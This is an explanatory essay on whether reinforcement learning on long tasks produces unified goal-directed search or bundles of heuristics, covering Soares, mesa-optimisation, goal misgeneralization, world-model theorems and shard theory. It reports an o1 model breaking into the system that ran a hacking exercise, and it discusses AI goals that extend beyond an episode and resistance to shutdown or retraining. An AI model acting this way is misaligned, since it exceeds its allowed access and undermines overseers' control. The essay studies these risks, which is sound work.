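# Whether training on long tasks favours unified goal-directed search over bundles of heuristics

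## Search, heuristics and what makes a task long

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, its designers score the result with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. AI companies use this method to turn language models into frontier agents, which are leading models trained further to act over many steps. AI safety researchers disagree about what kind of decision-making this training produces. Some expect long, unfamiliar tasks to produce a system that searches for ways to bring about one outcome. Others, including proponents of shard theory, expect a large collection of rules that each apply in particular contexts, and think this collection can keep growing more capable without merging into a single goal.

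Two delivery robots in the same office building can behave alike while choosing their routes differently. One follows rules it learned in training, such as turning left at a blocked door and heading for the window in the lift lobby. The other keeps a map of the floors, and at each junction it estimates how long several routes would take and picks the quickest. For months, nobody watching the deliveries can tell the robots apart, because training fitted the rules to the same corridors that the map shows. If builders then put up a wall, the map robot registers it and goes round, while the rule robot still turns left at a blocked door, even though that now leads to a dead end.

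Both robots have a *policy*, the learned function that turns what an agent observes into its next action. The dispute is about how that function works. An *episode* is one delivery, from start to final reward. The map is a *world model*, an internal representation that predicts what follows from actions. *Search*, or planning, means choosing an action by generating possible courses of action and comparing their predicted results. A *heuristic* is a learned rule that links features of a situation to an action without that comparison. *Model-free reinforcement learning* trains from reward alone, with no world model or search procedure built in, but leaving out a planner does not prevent training from producing one.

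A test of whether it has must not assume a familiar kind of planner. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. The agent can make these predictions by any means and does not need an explicit world model.

Behaviour alone is a poor guide to how a system chooses its actions, and one experiment offers a real counterpart to the two robots. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to continue turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. Given new origins and destinations, each produced a valid route about 99% of the time. The researchers then forced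 detours by replacing the network's choice with a random legal turn at 1% of steps. Valid routes fell to 69% for the shortest-route network but stayed at 99% for the random-walk network, which still produced valid routes 74% of the time when 75% of turns were random.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the more robust network, the one trained on random walks, was far from having recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the networks' internal activity and found that the random-walk network does hold a faithful map. Its activity identifies the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections, compared with 12.7% for the shortest-route network. The random-walk network's errors come mostly from losing track of where it is on the map. Yet both networks use what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass,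 an internal signal for the direction of the destination that favours turns leading that way. When they removed the compass from the random-walk network, its turns stayed legal but it became much worse at reaching distant destinations.

None of the mechanisms they describe compares whole routes. A network can therefore learn a good map without learning to search over it, and navigate by something close to a rule.

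### From rule to search by degrees

The two robots are caricatures, since every practical search uses heuristics to choose what to examine. A chess position has roughly thirty legal moves, so there are about 800,000 ways the next four moves could go, counting both players' moves. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, examined 80 thousand positions a second, while Stockfish, then the leading conventional engine, examined 70 million. AlphaZero still got better results, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), because a learned network directed its search to the promising lines of play.

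*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compares chess programs with and without search in a tournament. AlphaZero's move-choosing network had an Elo rating of 1777 without search. With 400 simulations before each move, AlphaZero's rating was 2470, a gap at which the stronger side should take about 98% of the points. But a different network, which Ruoss and colleagues trained on positions scored by Stockfish, reached 2299 in the same tournament with no search procedure.

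They call its play grandmaster-level because it reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think that term is too strong for the evidence, since nobody has evaluated these networks at the slow time controls of serious chess. They prefer "master", which is still remarkable for a program that chooses moves without search.

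The network that Miłosz and colleagues start from shows why asking whether a policy searches, yes or no, can mislead. Its makers trained it to reproduce how often a tree search had visited each move, so a single pass through the network now estimates which moves a search would have examined most. No search program runs around the network when it plays, but it learned its rules from the results of search. It may also do some looking ahead within that single pass, which only an examination of its internals could settle. It is more useful to ask how many alternatives a policy compares, how far ahead it compares them, and how much of its competence disappears when someone disables the comparison.

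### Three meanings of "long"

The word "long" is also ambiguous in the claim that long tasks favour search. A long task may take many steps. It may have a long *horizon*, which is the number of steps, or the time, between an action and the rewarded outcome. Or it may have great *look-ahead depth*, meaning that an agent must consider many future steps to choose well now.

A long task doesn't necessarily require more search than a short one. A video-game character that must run right for 500 steps to reach a coin has a long task with a long-delayed reward, but at almost every moment it only needs the rule "run right, jump if something is in the way". A chess problem with a forced mate in four is over after seven moves, counting both sides, but its first move may be a queen sacrifice that looks absurd to anyone who has not followed the line to the end.

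The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning deals with delay. In many set-ups the training algorithm tries to maximise the *discounted return*,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗ rₜ,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) offers a way to picture γ that suits the delivery robots: suppose that at every step the robot breaks down with probability 1 − γ. The discounted return is then the total reward one should expect before the breakdown. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) uses the same picture to define an *effective horizon* of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is also what the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to.

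With γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, and with γ = 0.999 it is 1,000. The reward for the coin 500 steps away keeps about 0.7% of its weight at γ = 0.99 and about 61% (0.999⁵⁰⁰) at γ = 0.999. A designer can therefore make the coin count about ninety times as much by raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999, but the agent needs no more foresight to run to the right than it did before.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured something much closer to look-ahead. They took 155 game environments (67 from Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen suite of video games, 33 small gridworlds) and calculated exactly how well each action turns out on average if the player acts at random from then on. In about two-thirds of the environments, always taking the action with the best average result is optimal.

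Their "effective horizon" is k + log_A(m), where k is the number of steps to plan exhaustively, A the number of available actions, and m the number of random continuations needed to judge each plan reliably. It is a different quantity from 1/(1 − γ), despite the shared name. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, it is at most 10.2. Planning one step ahead is enough there, and the rest of the figure comes from the number of random continuations. In another of their examples, every correct action earns a reward. Withholding all the rewards until the end of the episode greatly increases the delay but does not change the effective horizon.

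The same data suggest that ordinary training does better where the one-step question suffices. PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm, found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 environments where it does and in 15 of the 51 where it does not. These proportions may not carry over to frontier agents. The environments are deterministic, last between 10 and 200 steps and start from a fixed state, so a memorised sequence of actions can solve them, which is hardly true of a software project. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a game requires planning because it takes hundreds of steps. This matters because small game-playing agents supply much of the evidence in the dispute.

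How far an agent must look ahead also depends on how it approaches the task. A maze may have many confusing branches near the entrance but only one path back from the exit. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) reports this effect in neural networks. Models that wrote their answers from left to right had to learn to look several steps ahead, whereas models that could fill in the answer in any order worked backwards from the end, where each step only required looking up a neighbour. Both kinds could reach perfect accuracy. Training on a task designed to require deep look-ahead may therefore produce a policy that solves the task without it.

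### Planning, one target, and how far it reaches

Arguments about long-task training tend to conflate three claims. The *planning claim* is that training on long tasks produces search. The *single-target claim* is that the search becomes directed at the same target across situations, which is what "unified goal-directed search" means. The *reach claim* is that the target includes things that happen after the episode, the period over which training gives feedback.

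A system can complete a long task without planning, as the run to the coin shows, and a system that does plan may still have more than one target. The map robot, for example, could have one excellent route planner and several rules for when to call it. It would plan a route to the recipient when carrying a parcel, to the charger when its battery is low, and to the exit when the fire alarm sounds. It would search all day, but its target would change with the circumstances.

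An agent can pursue a single goal that extends no further than the end of the episode. A chess engine steers every position towards checkmate, whatever its opponent does, but its goal doesn't include the outcome of the next game. The discount factor γ doesn't determine how far a learned policy's goal extends, because γ sets how training weighs rewards and need not appear in the resulting policy. This matters for safety because an agent with a *beyond-episode goal* has a reason to care whether someone retrains it or switches it off afterwards. An agent whose goal ends with the episode lacks that reason, though it may still resist an interruption halfway through.

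In an influential version of the argument, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares holds that success at long tasks goes together with *wanting in the behaviourist sense*, which means reliably reaching an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever the internal mechanism. He adds that the outcome need not be the one the designers trained for. His thesis is closest to the single-target claim, but a rich enough set of rules could satisfy it as well as a planner could, at least for the obstacles the rules cover.

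### What each answer predicts

The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of agent can fail differently when their surroundings change. Suppose that during training every recipient sat beside a printer, and the map robot learned to plan routes to printers. If the printers are then moved to the basement, it will carry the post there efficiently, going round every obstacle. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what its designers meant the reward to teach. The rule robot is more likely to fail at parts of the task, because some of its rules still fit the rearranged building and others don't. It may deliver half the post and get stuck outside the lift with the rest.

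Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that competent failure is more worrying than incompetent failure. An incompetent agent may cause accidents, but a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its capabilities to bring about arbitrarily bad situations. The usual remedy, a better world model, may also backfire. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that this should make a planner less clumsy in unfamiliar surroundings, but if the planner scores outcomes by the wrong standard, better predictions only make it more skilled at reaching the wrong outcomes.

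Goal-directed behaviour does not, however, show that an agent is using search. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels of a Procgen game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. This counts as goal misgeneralization under their definition, which depends on whether an agent's behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some reward than like the output of a fixed device. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and adds that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal. Both definitions concern what an agent does or can do, so a planner with its target at the right-hand wall would meet them, and a handful of rules for running and jumping might too.

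## The argument that long, novel tasks require search

A planner and a set of rules can look alike from outside, so researchers who expect long tasks to produce search mostly argue from what the tasks require. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, published a short version of the argument in November 2023, titled *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. He was responding to people who had noticed that language models did not seem to want much, and who asked when believers in "agents" would change their minds. He replied that the same models were also poor at long projects, such as large, novel feats of engineering or a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing. He thought these were more or less the same fact, so an AI that became good at long projects would also start to behave as though it wanted things.

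Soares starts from the premise that the world is large, only partly visible to the agent, and full of unforeseen obstacles, so plans for steering it to a particular, hard-to-reach outcome will break. A further premise, mostly implicit in the post, is that plans can break in too many ways for anyone to write down every remedy in advance. An agent that succeeds reliably must therefore find remedies as it goes. Those remedies must also lead in the same direction, since an agent that pursued something new at each obstacle would rarely reach its original target. Soares concludes that such an agent will be a general-purpose remover of obstacles that keeps returning to some target.

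Soares borrows an illustration from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, regardless of how it worked inside. Soares treats wanting in this sense as a matter of degree, and thinks a chess program already has a little of it.

Soares calls his own point vague and almost tautological. If wanting an outcome just means reaching it despite obstacles, then an agent that completes a difficult bridge design did, in that sense, want to complete it. But it doesn't follow that the agent wants anything once the design is finished, or that the same want guided its work on an earlier tunnel design. The argument therefore supports a steady target within one project, while the single-target claim requires the same target across projects.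 Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, similarly objected that a system can be good at finding ways to reach whatever outcome a user names without pursuing any outcome of its own.

Soares adds the caveat that the target a system pursues need not be the one it was trained on, and he admits that he offers even less argument for this. His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but it produced people who want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and who later invented birth control. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy case to show how easily the two targets can differ. A button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that aims to press the button as often as possible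 behaves exactly like one that aims to light the lamp, until someone disconnects the button.

Soares expects an AI's actual goals to be a messy mix of things that correlated with success in training. He worries that an AI with such goals would treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle. But a mix of goals doesn't obviously amount to a single target. In a review beneath *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, a reader accepts that skill at long tasks is linked to pursuing goals, and points out that an AI could want both to finish a project and to act with integrity. If the desire to act with integrity were strong enough, it could override the desire to finish the project whenever the two conflicted.

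### Counting the branches

A small calculation supports the premise that nobody can write the whole plan in advance. Suppose a project has 20 decision points, and one of three unexpected events occurs at each. The project can then unfold in 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways, and a complete plan needs instructions for all of them. A large disk could store that many short instructions, but an agent has to learn them, and no training run on long projects will cover 3.5 billion different courses of events. Twenty decision points is also rather few for a long project. With 40, there are about 12 billion billion possible courses, and the instructions would no longer fit on the disk.

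Replanning avoids most of this work because the agent encounters only one of the 3.5 billion courses. It needs a model that predicts the results of its actions and a procedure for choosing among those actions, and it runs that procedure 20 times. It can't look ahead to the end each time, because the first run would then have to search the entire tree. If it looks four surprises ahead, each plan it considers has 3⁴ = 81 possible futures. It then has to judge how promising the situation is at the end of each one, usually with a heuristic.

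The calculation rules out memorised plans but not heuristics, because one heuristic can apply in many branches. If the right response depends only on which surprise has just happened, three rules cover all 3.5 billion courses. If it also depends on which decision point the project has reached, 60 rules are enough, and if the previous surprise matters as well, 174 are. The number of rules approaches the number of branches only if the right response depends on the whole history in a way that can't be described more briefly.

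Long tasks therefore favour search less when the right responses in different branches have more in common. A builder whose steel is late and a builder whose glass is late can both follow the same rule and ring another supplier. Soares is writing about novel tasks, where such rules are supposed to stop working, but tasks can be more or less novel. A new project can consist of familiar difficulties in an unfamiliar order, and the old rules may still work there. They fail when the combination changes the right response, as when a new wall turns the delivery robot's usual left turn into a dead end.

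### When training should favour a learned search

Even where search would be the better policy, training still has to find it, and Hubinger and colleagues set out conditions under which it might. They call a system an optimiser if it internally searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle is not an optimiser, although its designer was. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, they call the network a *mesa-optimiser* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") and the training algorithm the *base optimiser*.

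Finding a good policy takes some amount of selection, which Hubinger and colleagues (2019) measure in bits, one for each halving of the options. Training can do this selection in advance by tuning heuristics, or the network can do it by searching when it encounters the task. Simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network gains nothing by searching there. Hubinger and colleagues thought heuristics were also more efficient for many models of the time, because developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it. They named Go, chess and shogi as exceptions, since the best programs for those games had search built in.

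**Diversity of tasks** is their main reason to expect this balance to shift. Suppose that an environment contains N different task instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of selection to spend. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of search costs f(x) of them, and training must divide what remains among the N instances. The network, on the other hand, can devote all its search to the one instance in front of it. Training should then arrive at the x that maximises

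(P − f(x))/N + x.

An extra bit of search is worth having as long as it takes fewer than N bits of training. If P = 10,000 and, for illustration, f(x) = x², then with 10 instances the best policy does 5 bits of search and gets 997.5 bits from tuned heuristics. With 100 instances, it does 50 bits of search and gets 75 from heuristics. With 200 or more instances, the whole budget goes into search.

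Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The crucial one is that every instance needs its own policy, which a proponent of heuristics would deny. If the 100 instances fall into 10 families, each served by one policy, then N is effectively 10 and search's share falls back to 5 of about 1,000 bits. They concede that N is vague for a related reason, since it is unclear how many instances to count when they share broad features but differ in every detail.

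They thought that an ordinary model-free agent would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play chess well. The later search-free chess network of Ruoss and colleagues is only weak evidence against this, because the network learned from a program that searches, and it may still look ahead internally.

Compression is a second reason to expect search. Training tends to favour simple policies, and a search procedure can be a short description of a very long list of good moves. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a network on one long, complicated maze. A general method for finding a path is shorter than the list of turns, so strong pressure towards simplicity might produce a network that can solve every maze after training on only one. However, compression favours search only when no equally short rule solves the task. The rule "keep your left hand on the wall" is shorter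 than a search procedure, leads out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary, and involves no comparison of routes.

The network also needs enough **computation** to search. Larger networks can represent more algorithms, and a network that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a calculation. By contrast, a table that learns a separate output for every input can never be a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to work against search, because it favours preparing answers in advance. They also suggest that a network which has to predict people, who often pursue goals, might reuse the mechanisms it predicts them with to pursue goals of its own.

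However, training might never reach search, even if search is the best policy available. Training methods such as gradient descent change a network in small steps, and most of the steps have to improve its performance. Search needs options to compare, predictions of where they lead and a way of scoring the results, and these may help little until most of them are in place, whereas a heuristic can help by itself. Still, agents playing the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban did learn to search. Designers can also reduce the pressure towards learned search by training separate systems on narrow tasks, or by building in a search so that the network gains less from learning one.

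Hubinger and colleagues use the same evolutionary analogy as Soares, in which plants rely on simple inherited heuristics while animals with brains can work out what to do in new situations. But they note that the analogy is weakened by how evolution shapes a brain. It does so only indirectly, through DNA, which can carry limited information and so favours compact, general procedures. Training sets each of a network's weights directly, so it lacks that particular pressure.

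They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, though they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Their conditions therefore bear on the claim about planning, but not on the claim that the system has a single, stable goal.

### What a theorem about general agents proves

Replanning needs a model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment behaves, even if its designers never gave it a model.

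Their environments have a finite number of states, all fully visible to the agent. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal and chooses each action deterministically, based on the goal and the history so far. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ = 0.1, for example, its chance of success is at least 90% of a perfect agent's.

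An experimenter who can only set goals and watch the agent's choices can then work out the probabilities. Suppose that a lift button in the delivery robot's building works with an unknown probability p. The experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can turn left first and then have the button work at most k times in ten presses, or turn right first and then have it work more than k times in ten. The first turn shows which option the robot has chosen. The experimenter repeats this with larger and larger values of k. If p is 0.7, the chance that the button works more than six times is 65%, so at k = 6 a perfect robot turns right. The chance that it works at most seven times is 62%, so at k = 7 the robot turns left. The experimenter divides the value of k at which the robot switched, 7, by the ten presses and estimates that p is 0.7.

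A less than perfect robot may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is never larger than

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where p̂ is the estimate. Ten presses make a goal of depth 21, because each press involves getting to the button and then seeing the result, and the first turn adds one more sub-goal. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.17 at depth 21 and at most 0.05 at depth 201. An agent that achieves only a tenth of what is possible (δ = 0.9) gives the same 0.05 guarantee at depth 1,801. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore embody an accurate model, if it keeps up that modest success rate on deep enough goals.

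The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an event happens once in a thousand times, the error at depth 201 with δ = 0.1 can be 0.003, three times the event's probability. An agent may therefore meet the theorem's standard while treating the event as impossible. This matters for Soares's argument, which is about coping with surprises, because the theorem guarantees the least knowledge about rare ones.

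At depth 1 the formula divides by zero and guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent whose goals all concern the very next step can be perfect without a model, because it only has to know which action is most likely to succeed. It makes the same choice whether two actions succeed 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%, so its choices don't reveal the probabilities. Depth counts sub-goals, not steps, so a task can be long in steps and still have depth 1. For example, the 500-step run to a coin has one sub-goal, eventually reaching the coin. The main theorem therefore implies nothing about an agent that can do only that.

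Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. For the most experienced agents, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. But these agents had a built-in world model and used it to choose their actions. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether the procedure can recover a model from behaviour, but it doesn't show whether model-free training creates one.

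### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem proves that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct its environment. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that this doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner does, since an experimenter could look up the same either-or goals in the table and recover the same probabilities. The number of branches makes such a table impractical, but it doesn't rule out a set of rules that reproduces the table's entries from shared features. The taxi network trained on random walks is a real example of a system that has a faithful map but doesn't compare whole routes.

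A later extension makes the gap between knowing and planning clearer. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the original assumptions, so the result also covers agents that choose partly at random and agents that can't see the whole state of their environment. To be covered, these agents must achieve more than half of the best possible success rate, because an agent could achieve half by tossing a coin on an either-or goal.

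In the partly hidden environments, a perfect agent for the goals in the proof makes one considered choice at the start and then moves at random. This works because nothing penalises delay and random movement eventually brings the agent back to the right place. The agent must know the relevant probability to make that first choice, but it does not have to work out a route. Cifuentes adds that a time penalty might make the result false. The result also fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, because an agent that sees nothing of its surroundings can then be perfect without knowing them.

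Cifuentes also shows that the theorem holds for less versatile agents. For agents that don't randomise, either-or goals with two alternatives are enough, whereas the original proof used goals with a huge number of alternatives. The estimates also improve faster as depth increases. Requiring less versatility makes the theorem more relevant to real agents, which are never good at everything.

However, the theorem does not show that a competent agent has a single goal of its own. The experimenter learns about the environment by changing the goal and watching the agent change its behaviour to match. An agent that ignored its instructions and pursued one fixed outcome would fail most of the goals, so the theorem would not apply to it. If anything, the competence that Richens and colleagues assume is the ability to pursue whatever goal the agent is given. Such an agent might obey because of some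 further goal of its own, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

Agent developers have nonetheless taken the result as a reason to build world models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it as proof that general-purpose agents need them, and describes training a language model to predict how an agent's environment will respond. This model can be kept separate from the agent, or a single system can both predict and act. The second approach deliberately gives the agent one of the main components of search, but the theorem can't establish whether the agent then uses its predictions to compare courses of action.

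### The argument in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares put the argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). The book's online *Resources for Chapter 3*, which accompany the chapter "Learning to Want", summarise the thesis that training AIs to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things. As in 2023, "wanting" refers to behaviour, and the AI need not have anything like human feelings.

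The emphasis has moved, though, from long tasks to skill in general. Another of the book's online pages, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, argues that companies will keep pushing AIs to solve bigger problems and that this will make them more "driven". Its main example is OpenAI's o1 model, which had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a server in a hacking exercise. The server had failed to start, so the model found a way into the system that managed the exercise and launched a new copy of the server with a command that output the text. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that OpenAI had trained o1 to be good at solving puzzles in general, not to hack.

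The incident is a good example of persistence carrying over from one kind of problem to another, but it is weaker evidence about how o1 chose its actions. Scanning a network and restarting a broken service are standard steps in computer repair, and o1 could have either learned them as habits or compared several approaches before choosing one. The target also came from the exercise, and nothing in the episode indicates that o1 kept pursuing any goal after it had the text.

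The book also offers a reason why persistence might develop before the right target does. Tenacity helps even when an agent is aiming at something slightly wrong. The book's example is early humans, who had more evolutionary success if they worked to get hot food, sharper axes, popular friends and attractive partners. This adds to Soares's 2023 caveat, which the book develops in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For", by explaining how training could strengthen the pursuit of a proxy without correcting it. But the example has four targets, and a person can pursue each of them tenaciously in turn.

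*The Road to Wanting*, also part of the online material, places behaviour on a scale. Thermostats are near the bottom. Wasps can handle a much wider range of problems, especially when they learn from experience instead of following a fixed recipe. Animals that behave as though they want things are higher still, because general strategies work against more kinds of obstacle. Acquiring more heuristics and learning to search would both move a system up this scale, and the book's definition of wanting does not distinguish between them.

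Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about the book, grants that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences at all. For the dispute about training, whether we say an AI "wants" things matters less than what makes it persist. If search produces the persistence, the AI should also persist against obstacles unlike any in training, as long as its model covers them. If heuristics produce it, the persistence should extend as far as the features they respond to, which could be very far in a system with enough heuristics.

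## The reply that reinforced heuristics keep scaling

In 2022 the AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, which holds that an agent can learn to be very capable without acquiring one fixed goal. They started with how humans learn. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of someone seeing a friend smile. The sight activates the brain's reward system, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After enough repetitions, the person has a *shard*, a piece of learned decision-making that is active in situations like those where reward strengthened it. A friendship shard may make someone ring a friend on a free evening, but it doesn't affect how they fill in a tax return.

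The person in this story never has to think about reward, and Pope and Turner expect the same of AI agents. Reward changes an agent by strengthening whatever computation produced the rewarded action, and that computation may have been about parcels or doors rather than reward.

### What a single reward changes

Turner's version of the argument is mainly about policy-gradient methods, the family of model-free algorithms that includes PPO. After the agent takes action a in situation s, the algorithm changes the network's parameters θ by

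Δθ = α · A · ∇ log π(a|s).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and the gradient ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. A is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the outcome was than usual from that situation, and α is the learning rate. Reward affects the update only through A, which sets the size and sign of the change.

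Suppose the rule-following delivery robot comes to a blocked door and is equally likely to turn left or right. Its network gives each turn a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing each result by their total. The robot turns left and delivers the parcel sooner than usual, so the advantage is 1. The gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the left turn's logit and −0.5 for the right turn's. With a learning rate of 0.1, the logits move by +0.05 and −0.05, and the probability of turning left rises from 50% to 52.5%. If the advantage stayed at 1, a hundred such rewards would raise it to about 95%.

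The algorithm changes the logits by adjusting weights. In the simplest network, each logit is a sum of features multiplied by weights, where a feature is 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. The gradient for each weight includes its feature as a factor. At the blocked door, the "blocked door" feature is 1, so its weights move by the full 0.05, while the "lift lobby" feature is 0, so its weights don't move. The robot is now slightly more likely to turn left at the next blocked door, whether or not that is a good idea there. In a deep network, many situations share learned features, so an update in one situation can also change behaviour in others.

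*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) describes shards as cached behaviours that result directly from this kind of algorithm. Training finds what to do and stores the answer, so the agent doesn't have to work it out again when it acts.

### How shards combine

Several shards can be active at once. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* sets out the simplest picture, in which each active shard adds to the logits of the actions it favours and the network converts the totals into probabilities. Shard theorists call these contributions "bids". Suppose the recipient is to the robot's left and the charger is to its right. If a parcel shard adds 2 to the left turn and a battery shard adds 1 to the right turn, the robot turns left with 73% probability. If the battery runs low and the battery shard's bid rises to 4, that probability falls to 12%.

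A planner whose only goal was to deliver as much post as possible would also stop to charge, so charging doesn't show which kind of robot it is. The last delivery of the day might show the difference. If there is just enough charge left to finish, the planner delivers the parcel, whereas the robot with shards may go to the charger because the battery is low.

A more elaborate version includes a planner. In a December 2022 summary of shard theory in nine theses, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan (LawrenceC) illustrates this version with a baby that has learned to like juice. The baby's juice shard brings a memory of juice to the baby's attention, because in the past this led the planner to produce plans that ended in juice. The shard doesn't search for ways to get juice itself. Other shards influence the same planner, and all of them draw on one world model. *Disentangling Shard Theory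 into Atomic Claims* adds that the plans should become more consistent over time, since no shard benefits when the plans keep changing.

Shard theory is therefore compatible with extensive planning. It rules out only a single fixed objective that governs the planning in every situation. The map robot that plans routes to the recipient, the charger or the exit, depending on the circumstances, would fit the theory well. Of the three claims about long-task training, a shard theorist can accept the planning claim and still reject the single-target claim.

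The argument from compression doesn't rule out shards either. Just as a search procedure can replace a long list of stored plans, a network could replace a list of stored objectives by assembling a suitable one for each situation from a few shared parts. Such a network would be compact and capable of sophisticated planning, but its objective would still depend on the situation.

This flexibility makes the theory hard to test. LawrenceC points out that it doesn't specify what form the bids take, how much weight each shard has or how the planner combines them, and that nobody has a procedure for finding the shards in a given network. He adds that almost any policy can be divided into fragments, even that of an agent that maximises a single objective. Shard theory is distinctive in claiming that different fragments care about different things. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*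 argues that some of what training produces would belong to no shard. By the usual definition, a shard consists of computations that helped to bring about reward, but if an agent does something useless just before it earns a reward, the algorithm strengthens that action too. Turner himself has said that calling it a "theory" may have been a mistake, and he later looked for shards directly in a network trained to solve mazes.

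### Training can only select what the agent tries

The more definite part of the reply is Turner's objection to arguments that training will produce a property because it "selects for" that property. LawrenceC argues, for example, that reinforcement learning selects for agents that get more reward, so sufficiently sophisticated agents should come to pursue reward or something very close to it. Paul Christiano has similarly argued that an agent should maximise reward in any episode that appears in training, since the algorithm would select for that.

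Turner replies that trained agents often fail to maximise reward, even in training. They die in video games and play imperfect chess. Updates come only from what the agent did, so a strategy it never tries has no effect on its parameters, however good it is. Turner imagines a glitch in the game StarCraft that would give the program AlphaStar a reward of one million after an exact sequence of 300 actions. A policy that maximised reward would use the glitch, but training would not produce that policy in any realistic amount of time.

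The probabilities support his claim. If the program had a 90% chance of choosing each correct action, it would complete the sequence about once in 50 trillion attempts. Even a reward of a billion would make no difference, because the algorithm has nothing to reinforce until the first success. Other updates may also make the program less likely to find the glitch. When the delivery robot was rewarded for turning left, the logit for turning right fell by 0.05, even though the robot hadn't tried turning right and it might have been the better choice.

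Turner suggests that for this reason even unlimited training might never find the glitch, though he says he hasn't checked the mathematics. His argument holds if the chance of finding the glitch in each game shrinks fast enough. If that chance starts at one in a million and halves every thousand games, the chance of ever finding the glitch is about 0.14%.

He also compares selection arguments to the reasoning of a gunsmith who knows a little about evolution. The gunsmith expects wolves to evolve sniper rifles because a wolf with a rifle would have an enormous advantage over other wolves, but no series of mutations leads to rifles. The same objection applies to learned search. Training may still be able to reach search, but someone has to check whether there is a path to it.

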